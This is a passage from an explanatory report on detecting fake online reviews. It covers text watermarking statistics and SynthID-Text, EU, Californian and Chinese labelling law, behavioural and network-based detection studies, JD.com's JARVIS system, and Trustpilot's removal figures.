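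### Testing a 45-token review

The tester converts the count into a z-score, which measures how far it lies above what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. An unmarked text has γT green tokens on average, and the square root is the standard deviation of its green token count.

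If γ is 0.5, a human-written review of 45 tokens, the Trustpilot average, has 22.5 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3.35. A review with 32 green tokens has a z-score of about 2.8. On a bell curve, about 0.23% of human-written reviews would score that high, or about 160,000 false alarms in 70 million.

The bell curve is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-score tests produce more false alarms than expected. Counting the possible outcomes exactly gives a false-alarm rate of 0.33%, or about 230,000 false alarms.

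A threshold of z = 4, the example in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, would require 36 green tokens out of 45. That would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss most marked reviews, which average 32 green tokens under the table's assumption that the watermark makes 71% of tokens green.

| Green tokens required | Marked reviews caught | False alarm rate | False alarms in 70 million human reviews |
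|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 45 | 57% | 0.33% | 230,000 |
| 36 of 45 | 12% | 0.003% | 2,300 |

With the same watermark and the stricter threshold, the test would catch about 90% of texts with 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Pooling many short reviews from one source would have a similar effect, if the platform knew which reviews came from the same source.

A platform can calculate a watermark test's false alarm rate mathematically, instead of estimating it from old reviews as it would for a classifier. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) adds that the test checks for a key, not a writing style. The evidence that classifiers wrongly flag people writing in a second language therefore does not carry over directly. Stock phrases could still cause false alarms. With a single fixed key, "Great product, fast delivery, would buy again" gets the same score every time,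 so if it happened to be mostly green, the test would flag every customer who wrote it.

### SynthID-Text

The best-known watermark in commercial use is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Google has used it in its Gemini products since 2024. Claude uses a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

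SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament rather than by raising the scores of half the vocabulary. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens (generally four, according to *Watermarking* (2026)) determine each candidate's g-value, a random-looking number. The candidate with the higher g-value wins each match, and every round uses fresh g-values. To test a text, a program with the key recalculates and averages the g-values of the text's tokens.

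The simplest version has one match between two words drawn from the model's probabilities. Each word has a g-value of 0 or 1, the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose the model's next word is "great" with a probability of 50%, "good" with 30% and "lovely" with 20%. The two draws are the same word 38% of the time. The key then can't affect the choice, and the average g-value is 0.5. The other 62% of the time, the winner has a g-value of 0 only if both candidates do, so the average is 0.75. Overall, marked text averages about 0.66 at such positions and human text averages 0.5. Where the model is certain of the next word, both average 0.5.

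Because the g-values are effectively random, the model still picks each word about as often, over many contexts, as it would without the watermark. This is the "non-distortionary" mode. A "distortionary" mode gives a stronger signal but slightly lowers quality, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research.

Dathathri and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods on several public models. In their largest test, which covered about 20 million live Gemini responses, they found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked text. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not make Gemini's answers worse, but it does not show how many short texts a tester could identify as watermarked.

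Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection on two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered about 500 open-ended questions with the watermark and without it. The researchers used the watermark's non-distortionary mode and set the detection threshold at a 1% false alarm rate. They detected 39% of marked text at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code, detection was barely better than chance.

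They scored texts by the plain average of the g-values, but the trained detector that comes with SynthID-Text might do better. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids that detector because a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation, and a statistical test has a calculable false alarm rate.

If the evidence for a watermark grows with the square root of a text's length, the 39% catch rate at 200 tokens would fall to about 9% for a 45-token review. The measured gain from 200 to 400 tokens was smaller than this rule predicts, so the drop for shorter texts may also be smaller, with a catch rate nearer 15%. On the hypothetical site, even if all 50,000 fakes carried the watermark, the test would catch between 4,500 and 7,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 other reviews.

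A good classifier probably does much better than a watermark on short reviews, at least for models it was trained on. If Pangram's scores follow bell curves, the AUROC that Jabarian and Imas measured on texts of under 50 words implies that it catches at least about 56% of machine-written ones at the same false alarm rate. A watermark looks more useful for long reviews and in the weeks after a release like GPT-5, when classifiers trained on older models may fail.

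### Who has to cooperate

A watermark exists only if the company whose model wrote the text adds it, whereas a classifier works without that company's help. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark covers text and code that its models generate in the EU. A forger outside the EU could presumably get unmarked text from OpenAI, even for reviews aimed at European shoppers.

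The platform also needs the key or access to a testing service. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations such as regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, but does not list review platforms. Selected businesses may check their own Claude output, which might let a shop test the review summaries it had Claude write, but not its customers' reviews.

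OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is offering access to researchers first. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's Gemini gives only a yes-or-no answer, so an outsider cannot choose a stricter threshold. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, is "disappointed" at the lack of effective tools for the public.

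Anthropic's test cannot detect another company's watermark, so a platform would have to run a separate test for each company. Five tests that each wrongly flag 0.33% of human reviews would together wrongly flag about 1.6% of them.

Downloadable models are the largest gap in watermarking. The program adds the watermark as it draws each token, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Muse-Glimmer is downloadable, so a platform cannot count on a watermark to identify text from the models that its classifier misses.

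Editing also weakens the signal. Light edits usually leave enough of it to detect in a long text, but a full rewrite removes it. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theorem that anyone who can judge quality and produce rewrites can remove any watermark without making the text worse. Many people evidently want to remove watermarks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program that its makers said would remove the company's watermark had more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

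### Honest reviews with a watermark

Like a text classifier, a watermark test cannot show whether the reviewer's experience was real. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, while a text that Claude only proofread may contain too few changes for the test to detect. If a customer writes an honest review in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation would therefore carry the same kind of watermark as a fake review written by Claude.

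OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it. It was concerned that the watermark would burden non-native speakers more than others.

The problem gets worse if forgers avoid models with a watermark. Suppose the hypothetical site again has 50,000 machine-written fakes and 50,000 honest reviews drafted with AI, but all the honest drafts carry a watermark and only a fifth of the fakes do. Even a test that made no mistakes would flag 10,000 fakes and 50,000 honest reviews, so only one flagged review in six would be fake. Because only forgers have a reason to switch models, a policy of removing marked reviews would probably affect more and more honest customers over time.

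A different kind of watermark could provide more evidence of fraud. Nemecek and colleagues describe watermarks that carry a short message, such as an account number, or that use a separate key for each customer. These could show that one account with an AI company had produced 200 reviews of the same lamp. Platforms usually can't link reviews in this way.

But Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information. Many users objected to the announcement because they suspected it did, and nobody outside the company can check how it assigns its keys. A short review would also have little room for an account number, since even the presence of a watermark is barely detectable in 45 tokens.

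### The law in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market have until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

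The article sets no minimum length, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They may leave shorter text unmarked because current methods often cannot mark it with even basic reliability. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance.

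Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, more than four times the length of the average Trustpilot review. A company can therefore follow the code without marking a typical review. If a forger requests ten reviews at once, the answer runs to about 450 tokens and the code's commitment applies, but each posted review would still contain only about 45 tokens of evidence.

The code also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves. Those who must get access include regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers, but the code does not name review platforms. It encourages companies to work with platforms to make detection available there. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors interoperable, for example through a shared testing service or a public signpost in the text that shows which detector to use. With either one, a platform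 could avoid running every company's test on every review.

For short reviews, logging looks more promising than a watermark. Under the code, a company may log its models' output and let others check whether a text appears in the log. An exact match on 33 words would be strong evidence, though 33 words are far too few for a statistical test. But simple editing would defeat an exact match, and the company would have to store what its customers generate. The code treats logs as an optional supplement, subject to privacy safeguards and limits on how long companies keep them.

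Article 50(4) separately requires those who use AI to publish text to disclose that use if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. A review of a kettle probably does not qualify as such text, so a customer who posts one would not have to label it under this article. Laws against fake reviews apply separately.

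### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act does not help with review text because its duties do not cover text. The first duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), and apply to AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must offer a free detection tool and put disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, so the act could apply to an AI-generated photograph in a customer's review. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, also required a detection tool for text, but the legislature removed text before the bill became law, as LexBlog explains.

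China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text and set no minimum length. They require AI services to attach visible labels to generated text and put hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A person who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms that distribute content must check files for hidden labels and tell readers what they find.

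These duties probably extend to sites that publish reviews, but they depend on labels that rarely reach a review form. Metadata is stored in a file and is lost when someone pastes in plain text. A forger can also leave out the visible label, which breaks the rules but leaves nothing in the wording for the platform to find.

No review platform appears to test its customers' reviews for watermarks yet. A platform that gained access to a watermark detector would benefit most from testing reviews of 150 words or more, because the European code covers them and they contain enough text for the test.

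## Studies of reviewer behaviour, metadata and networks

Classifiers and watermark tests use only the text of a review. Platforms also record which account posted it, when, from what device and often after what purchase. A new language model does not change these records, so detection based on them should not suddenly lose accuracy when a model is released, as some classifiers did. But that accuracy is hard to measure because researchers seldom know which reviews on a real site are fake.

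### Signals outside the text

Fake reviews often arrive in bursts. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, compared people whose reviews Yelp's filter had hidden with other reviewers in the Chicago area. Three quarters of the filtered reviewers had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* also describes research in which several fake reviewers tended to review the same products within a short time. A forger can avoid bursts by spacing reviews out, but the delay hurts a seller whose new product has no reviews yet.

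An account's age is hard to fake because nobody can backdate an account. A forger who needs a three-year-old account must have opened it three years ago or get hold of someone else's. The account also needs a believable history, which language models have made easier to produce because they can write years' worth of harmless reviews for very little money.

Rating deviation is the gap between a reviewer's stars and everyone else's. A forger can't change a product's average rating without deviating from it. If a lamp has 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, ten five-star fakes raise the average to 3.8, while ten less conspicuous four-star fakes raise it only to 3.6. Honest customers also disagree with the majority, so deviation is a more useful signal across an account's whole history than in a single review.

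Several accounts on one phone or network address may belong to one person, who would have to pay for more devices and connections to separate them. But families share tablets, and hotel guests may post over the hotel's Wi-Fi, so a shared device or address alone proves little. There is hardly any public evidence on how well this signal works. Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2021), in *Fraud Review Detection*, note that earlier surveys left out device and network addresses. Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that Yelp used them, along with mouse movements and session logs, but had no access to the data.

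Faking a purchase record costs more than generating the review text. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all the sellers observed had reviewers buy the product on Amazon, then refunded the price through PayPal once a five-star review appeared. Suppose a $20 lamp costs $6 to make and the site keeps a 15% commission. The seller receives $17, refunds $20 and gives up the lamp, so each fake review costs $9 before tax and fees. A thousand would cost $9,000, while generating the text for all of them would cost about 3 cents at GPT-4o mini's 2024 price.

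Attacking a rival costs even more, because the attacker pays the full $20 and the rival keeps the profit. He and colleagues suggest this as one reason the sellers they observed bought only positive reviews. Sites that accept reviews without a purchase lack this protection. Where a site accepts both verified and unverified reviews, researchers can use the verified ones as a comparison group.

Weak signals become much stronger in combination. Suppose that 5% of reviews are fake and that each of two signals is ten times as common among fakes as among honest reviews. A review with one signal has a 34% chance of being fake, and a review with both has an 84% chance. These figures assume that the signals are independent within each group. Honest newcomers may often post in bursts too, so the real gain from combining signals is probably smaller.

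### How a network exposes a group

Links between accounts can reveal a group even when each member looks ordinary. Imagine a shop with 10,000 products and 100,000 reviewers, where each product has 40 reviews. Four accounts have each posted three well-written reviews, months apart:

| Account | Lamp | Kettle | Dog bed | Yoga mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | |
| B | Reviewed | Reviewed | | Reviewed |
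| C | Reviewed | | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| D | | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |

A moderator who read the 12 reviews one by one would find nothing wrong, but a program that links products by their shared reviewers would find that every pair of the four products has two reviewers in common. If customers chose products at random, about one pair in 7,900 would share two or more reviewers. The shop has nearly 50 million pairs of products, so roughly 6,300 would do so by chance, and a single such pair is weak evidence of fake reviews. A group of four products in which every pair shares two reviewers would practically never arise by chance.

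The clustering coefficient measures this as the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The lamp has three neighbours, and all three pairs of them share reviewers, so its coefficient is 1. A toaster whose three neighbours shared no reviewers with one another would have a coefficient of 0.

Real customers may well review related products, such as a tent and a sleeping bag, so the platform has to compare the overlap in reviewers with what is normal for similar products. Links can still help identify fake reviewers when their individual behaviour doesn't. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes a system called Two-Face, whose developers found that review manipulators behaved much like regular users and were easier to identify through their connections.

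### Studies that rely on Yelp's filter

Yelp lets the public see the reviews that its filter hides, and many researchers have treated those as the fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered about 14%. They trained classifiers on balanced samples with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy on hotels | Accuracy on restaurants |
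|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 64% | 68% |
| Behaviour | 83% | 83% |
| Both | 85% | 86% |

The same text method had been about 90% accurate on fake hotel reviews that researchers paid people $1 each to write. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on those fakes and tested it on Yelp hotel reviews, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%. Tests on fakes made for research were therefore misleading well before language models were used to write them.

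The comparison is weaker evidence for behaviour than it looks, because the classifier was trained to reproduce the decisions of Yelp's filter. If the filter used behaviour, as Mukherjee and colleagues concluded it probably did, behaviour would predict its decisions whether or not they were right. They regard the unusual behaviour of filtered reviewers as evidence that the filter worked, but a filter that hid unusual reviewers, honest or not, would produce the same pattern.

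Two of their five "behavioural" measures, the average length of a reviewer's posts and the similarity between them, also came from the text. Dropping length lowered accuracy by four to five percentage points, more than dropping any other measure. Most filtered reviewers wrote short reviews, perhaps because a paid writer has little to describe and little reason to spend time on it. A language model can write 200 words as easily as 50, so length is probably a much weaker signal now.

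One of the other measures is hard to believe. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 85% of the filtered reviewers gave four or five stars in more than 80% of their reviews, and that about 80% differed from the consensus by more than 2.5 stars on average. For both to be true, most of these reviewers must have praised mainly businesses that everyone else rated below three stars.

The combined classifier is also too inaccurate for automatic removal. Among restaurant reviews, it caught 87% of the filtered ones and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. At those rates, on the hypothetical site with 50,000 fakes among a million reviews, it would wrongly flag about 152,000 reviews, and only 22% of its flags would be correct.

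*Collective Opinion Spam Detection* (Rayana and Akoglu, 2015) combines text, metadata and the network in one method. It first gives each reviewer, review and business a level of suspicion based on clues such as timing, ratings and wording. It then passes suspicion along the links between them, repeating this until the levels settle. For example, a reviewer who looks ordinary becomes more suspicious if suspicious accounts praised the same businesses. The method doesn't require labelled reviews, although a few can help.

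They tested the method on Yelp data that other researchers still use. According to Stony Brook University, the largest of the three sets contains 608,598 reviews of 5,044 restaurants by 260,277 people. The labels come from Yelp's filter, which is imperfect, so the university calls them "near" ground truth. The average reviewer in the largest set wrote only 2.3 of its reviews, so a detection program often has little history to use.

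Onder (2026) used a far larger dataset of over 5 million Yelp reviews from 2005 to 2022. Detection based on behaviour alone scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for text alone and about 0.90 for both together. To the extent that accounts were labelled suspicious because of their behaviour, the comparison favours behaviour. The small gain from adding text is also a poor guide to the present, because the data end just as ChatGPT appeared.

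Onder flagged 5,901 accounts, and about 15% of Yelp's Elite reviewers passed the same cutoff. Some of these Elite reviewers may be fraudsters, since Spero and Dean both say that fraudsters want the badge. But Elite reviewers also post a lot, and a score that responds to heavy posting would flag honest enthusiasts. A platform would have to investigate a sample of the flagged Elite accounts to tell which explanation is right.

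### Catching sellers who buy reviews

He and colleagues avoided the filter problem by watching sellers buy reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, their research assistants visited Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and collected a random sample of about 1,500 Amazon products. The groups had about 16,000 members each on average and received 568 requests a day. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing products that often appeared in the same search results.

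They trained a random forest on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest:

| Evidence | AUROC | Buyers of fake reviews caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Metadata, such as timing and ratings | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Text | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

Two network measures alone, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, reached an AUROC of 0.88. Eigenvector centrality is high when a product shares reviewers with products that themselves have high centrality. Sellers who buy reviews get them from people in the recruitment groups, a much smaller pool than the millions of customers who review ordinary products.

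This is the best evidence in the field on which products had fake reviews, but network data outperformed metadata and text only slightly. The measured lead may be somewhat overstated, because all the known buyers came from Facebook groups and may have shared reviewers more than buyers who recruit elsewhere. It is just as likely to be understated, because some of the comparison products probably bought reviews undetected, and the classifier would have been right to flag them.

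The stronger argument for network evidence is that a seller can reword a fake review for free but needs a larger pool of reviewers to change the network. Since 2020, language models have made rewording easier but have done little to help sellers change the network.

He and colleagues also sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters by their metadata and network measures, without using labels. Two of the clusters held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. However, they had no direct evidence for these products, so they used their own classifier to identify the suspected buyers. The classifier used many of the same measures as the clustering, which made the two methods likely to agree.

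If 5% of a site's products had bought reviews, the classifier that used all the evidence would be right about only 27% of the products it flagged. He and colleagues warn against banning sellers on this basis, partly because a seller could get a rival banned by buying fake reviews for it. They suggest ranking suspected products lower in search results, which would remove the benefit of the fakes and do less damage than a ban when the classifier is wrong.

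### Machine-written spam in a review network

Unlike the studies above, *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector, FraudSquad, designed to find machine-written reviews. The researchers had versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek each write five positive reviews for each of 500 poorly rated Amazon products. They added these fakes to 86,758 real reviews from 2022, as if forgers had taken over existing customers' accounts and posted two fakes from each.

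FraudSquad combines the text with the network as follows:

1. BERT, a small language model from 2018, converts each review into a list of numbers.
2. The program links reviews by the same account, reviews of the same product with the same star rating, and reviews of the same product from the same month.
3. For each review, it calculates a weighted average of the linked reviews' numbers and mixes this with the review's own. It also takes account of any linked reviews that it already knows to be fake or genuine.
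4. It repeats the third step, so that information also arrives from reviews two links away, and a final layer produces a probability that the review is spam.

In the third step, more relevant linked reviews get more weight. The weight of linked review *j*, with relevance score *s*ⱼ, is exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the linked reviews. With three linked reviews that score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each. The program learns to calculate the scores during training.

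FraudSquad learned from labels on only 1% of the reviews, including about 25 fakes. When it flagged the most suspicious 3% of all reviews, it caught 96% to 99% of the fakes, with a precision of 89% to 92%. Because fakes made up 2.8% of the reviews, the highest possible precision at that threshold was about 93%.

The simulation made detection easier than it would be on a real site. Each targeted product received five fakes, all with five stars and all within five days of its first real review. FraudSquad links reviews by product, star rating and month, so the fakes for each product were nearly always neighbours in the network. All the fakes in each test also came from one model and one prompt, which makes their wording easier to recognise.

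On real Yelp hotel reviews, again with the filter's decisions as labels, FraudSquad's AUROC was only 0.70. It caught 38% of the filtered reviews, and 34% of the reviews it flagged had been filtered, compared with 13% of reviews picked at random. The training data explain part of this weakness, because 1% of such a small set contains only about eight fakes. Still, a detector that is nearly perfect on planted fakes can be weak on fakes caught by a real filter.

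The simulation is more informative about stolen accounts. These accounts had genuine histories, so the detector must have caught the fakes by their wording and their links to other reviews of the same product. Liu and colleagues found that adding the network improved on text alone in every dataset, most of all for human-written spam. They did not test FraudSquad on reviews from a model missing from its training data. If a new release changes the wording as much as GPT-5 did, the text half of the detector could fail while the network half continued to work.

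### What adaptation costs

Forgers can respond to all of these signals, so it is most useful for a platform to know how much each response adds to the price of a fake review that escapes removal.

In the earlier example, ten reviews from an account with $50 of purchases cost $5 each. If network detection made it too risky to use an account more than once, each review would cost $50:

| Text detector's catch rate | Cost of a surviving review at ten per account | Cost at one per account |
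|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50 | $500 |
| 27% | $7 | $68 |

A surviving review would cost $68 with a failing text detector and single-use accounts, compared with $50 with a good text detector and reusable accounts. Network evidence could therefore compensate for a text detector that fails in the weeks after a release like GPT-5. As before, the figures are only illustrative.

Slower posting reduces bursts but delays the benefit, and it does nothing about reviewers shared between products. Older accounts avoid the suspicion that new ones attract, but forgers have to maintain, buy or steal them, and lose that investment whenever a platform closes one. According to He and colleagues, platforms tend to trust experienced reviewers, some of whom post many fakes. An old account is worth less to a forger if the platform continues to check its links.

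Real purchases are the most serious adaptation because they turn a fake review into a verified one, but they evidently do not hide the links between reviewers. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) studied recruited reviewers who buy real products. Using only public data, their method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts it found, 87 involved products they had separately seen in Facebook recruitment groups.

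The 87 is more useful than the 92.2%, which is a catch rate given without a false alarm rate. Overgoor and colleagues also estimate that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews belonged to a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be honest, because the estimate counts reviews that fit a pattern.

AI agents could weaken the signals that are hard to fake mainly because of the labour involved. An agent can run an account from day to day, vary its activity and give it a consistent character, all of which a person once had to do. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested a detector on agents that create fake profiles to manipulate a shop's recommendations. The detector combines the text and the network with the time between successive events, which helps it recognise bursts of activity. Its F1 score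 averaged 0.87 across five kinds of attack and four datasets. On attacks by one kind of AI agent, it did 10.9 percentage points better than the best text-only detector.

These attacks were simulated, and nobody has shown how agents would behave after repeated encounters with a working detector. An agent still can't make an account older or buy a product for free, and each new account still needs a device and a means of payment. The main danger is probably that agents will let forgers run far larger pools of accounts. Bought reviews cluster because they come from a small pool of accounts, so network detection would weaken if accounts were cheap enough to use only once. How long it stays effective will depend largely on what platforms require before an account can post.

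### New accounts, single reviews and privacy

Behaviour is least informative for new accounts, which researchers call the cold-start problem. A platform could hold back every first review, but this would mostly affect honest customers. Suppose that 80% of the fakes on the hypothetical site and 40% of the other reviews come from first-time reviewers. Holding these reviews would stop 40,000 fakes and delay 380,000 other reviews, so more than nine in ten of the held reviews would not be fakes.

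An account that posts only once has no history and creates no link between products. Shehnepoor and colleagues describe an earlier method that compares the wording and topics of reviews to find one person behind several such accounts, with a precision of up to 80% on Yelp. Language models have probably made this harder. When Liu and colleagues asked for varied reviews of each product, the generated reviews shared few phrases.

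The pattern of a product's reviews may still provide evidence. If thirty first-time reviewers all give a new kettle five stars in one week, the group is suspicious even if no single reviewer is. The platform could delay updating the kettle's rating while it investigates, without accusing any one customer. But a popular launch or a television appearance can produce the same pattern.

More data would help with all of these cases, but collecting it reduces customers' privacy. Requiring reviewers to show their name, location and photograph does not appear to justify that loss. Penn State's *Five practices fight fake online reviews, build consumer trust* summarises research which found that such disclosure added nothing to consumer trust or website performance once a site monitored reviews, exposed cheating businesses, built a community and rewarded trusted reviewers. Disclosure might still help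 a platform catch fakes, but platforms can also check devices and payments without publishing anyone's identity.

Privacy also limits research. *Let Relations Speak* (Zuo, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that real fraud networks usually contain only numerical data because of privacy and security rules. *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the original text is hard to obtain and that some network methods struggle when fraudsters imitate normal behaviour. Zuo and colleagues tested their method on Yelp reviews that researchers had already used in 2015 and on an even older Amazon collection. Success on those reviews is weak evidence that the method would detect agents or forgers who write with current models.

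Platforms have newer data and can combine text with private records, as the Chinese retailer JD.com does in the production system that *JARVIS* (2026) describes. Outsiders usually can't check the results. Overgoor and colleagues' method is promising because regulators and journalists can use it without a platform's permission.

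## What platforms report and what outside investigators find

Few platforms explain how they use their private records or how well their systems work. JD.com is an exception. In February 2026 its engineers published *JARVIS*, which describes a system that covers the retailer's whole site and compares it with JD.com's existing one. Other platforms mostly publish the number of reviews they have removed. Consumer groups, journalists and regulators have added some evidence by buying fake reviews and investigating the people who sell them.

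### How JD.com's system judges a review

JARVIS looks for deceptive reviews in general, whether a person or a machine wrote them. It examines a suspicious review in three steps:

1. It finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. Half of the similarity score depends on meaning and half on shared words. Photographs count too, and a vision model describes each one in words so that the program can compare the descriptions.
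2. It builds a graph that links these reviews to users, devices, network addresses and products. It then adds other reviews from the same users or devices, provided their dates are close enough.
3. A language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) reads the evidence. Its prompt asks whether the shared accounts and devices suggest collusion and whether the reviews are unnaturally alike in style. It produces a risk score, a verdict and the chain of evidence behind them.

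JD.com acts automatically on high-risk reviews and sends medium-risk ones to human moderators, along with the evidence.

If a customer praises a lamp in much the same words that someone else used for a kettle last week, the resemblance alone is weak evidence of a campaign. The model has much stronger evidence if both accounts have logged in on one phone and a third account on that phone praised a toaster the same day.

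JARVIS compares reviews with one another, so it needs no training on text from any particular generator. It should therefore be less affected than a text classifier by the release of a new model such as GPT-5, although the engineers did not test it across successive models.

### Results at JD.com

The engineers collected 300,000 reviews from 15 product categories, trained the competing methods on one part, and tested every method on the rest.

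| Method | Main evidence | Precision | Catch rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS | Text, images and links | 98.8% | 90.1% | 0.942 |
| JD.com's existing system | Text classifier plus graph model | 95.3% | 83.0% | 0.887 |
| He and colleagues' method | Network | 80.3% | 81.5% | 0.809 |
| *Combat AI With AI* | Text | 91.6% | 64.8% | 0.759 |
| A graph network from 2019 | Text and links | 91.7% | 69.2% | 0.743 |
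| FraudSquad | Text and links | 68.6% | 60.1% | 0.641 |

The F1 score for the 2019 graph network looks like a mistake, since its precision and catch rate give 0.789.

For every 10,000 deceptive reviews in such a collection, JARVIS would catch 9,010 and wrongly flag about 110 honest ones, while the existing system would catch 8,300 and wrongly flag about 410. FraudSquad did worst, although it had caught 96% to 99% of the fakes its own developers planted among Amazon reviews. JD.com's engineers ran the comparison themselves and gave all the methods the same underlying language models, which may have disadvantaged some competitors.

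The larger uncertainty is how JD.com decided which of the 300,000 reviews were deceptive, which the paper does not explain. If the decisions came from its moderators and earlier systems, a fake that all of them had missed would count as honest, and the catch rates would be too high. The paper also does not give the proportion of deceptive reviews in the test. If half were deceptive, JARVIS's false alarm rate was about 1.1%, and its precision on a site where 5% of reviews are deceptive would be about 81% instead of 98.8%.

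The engineers also removed parts of JARVIS to find out which mattered. Taking users, devices and other entities out of the graph hurt performance more than taking out the similar reviews. Removing the comparison of meaning sharply lowered both precision and the catch rate, while removing the images or the comparison of shared words mainly lowered the catch rate. These results support the argument for using evidence outside the text, but JARVIS evidently needs the text too.

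JD.com then tested JARVIS on its live site, which receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day. Compared with the existing system, JARVIS caught 27% more deceptive reviews, improved precision after manual checks by 2.2%, and cut the time per manual check by 75%. Moderators found the verdict right and the evidence persuasive in 96.4% of the model's analyses.

The live result also gives a rough measure of how much the existing system missed. Even if JARVIS had caught every deceptive review it was given, a 27% improvement would mean that the existing system had caught at most 79% of them. In the offline test the figure was 83%, so that test probably overstated the existing system's performance slightly. A platform that runs a new detector beside an old one can always calculate such a limit, but the comparison gives no information about the fakes that both detectors miss.

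To save computing power, JD.com runs JARVIS only when review statistics look abnormal or a moderator asks for a check. JARVIS might therefore never examine a campaign that is too small or too slow to disturb the statistics.

### Removal figures from Trustpilot, Google and Amazon

Trustpilot publishes the number of reviews it receives as well as the number it removes, so anyone can calculate a rate:

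| Year | Reviews submitted | Reviews removed | Share removed | Share of removals made automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39 million | 2.2 million | 5.7% | About 70% |
| 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% | 90% |
| 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | 91% |

The 2020 figures come from DIGIT and include reviews removed as "harmful" as well as fake ones. The 2024 figures come from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* and from TechInformed, which also reports that automatic removals rose by 53% that year. The latest figures come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) and Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, submissions grew by 15% and removals by 73%.

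Trustpilot warned that "bad actors" are using AI to scale up their deception, and the jump in removals is consistent with that warning. But the 7.8 million removed reviews include fakes written by people, so the total does not show how much of the increase came from language models. Trustpilot also uses generative AI to detect fakes, and better detection would have increased removals too.

The 91% figure is the share of Trustpilot's removals that software made without a person. NewsIreland.EU reports that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake feedback, which could be misread as the share of all fakes caught. If Trustpilot had missed another 7.8 million fakes, the figure would still be 91%, but software would have caught only about 46% of all the fakes.

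Business Quarter reports that more than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025, so at least a third of the year's submissions came from accounts with no reviewing history. Behavioural evidence is weakest for these accounts. Trustpilot has more than 200 specialists to handle complex cases, about one for every 350,000 submissions.

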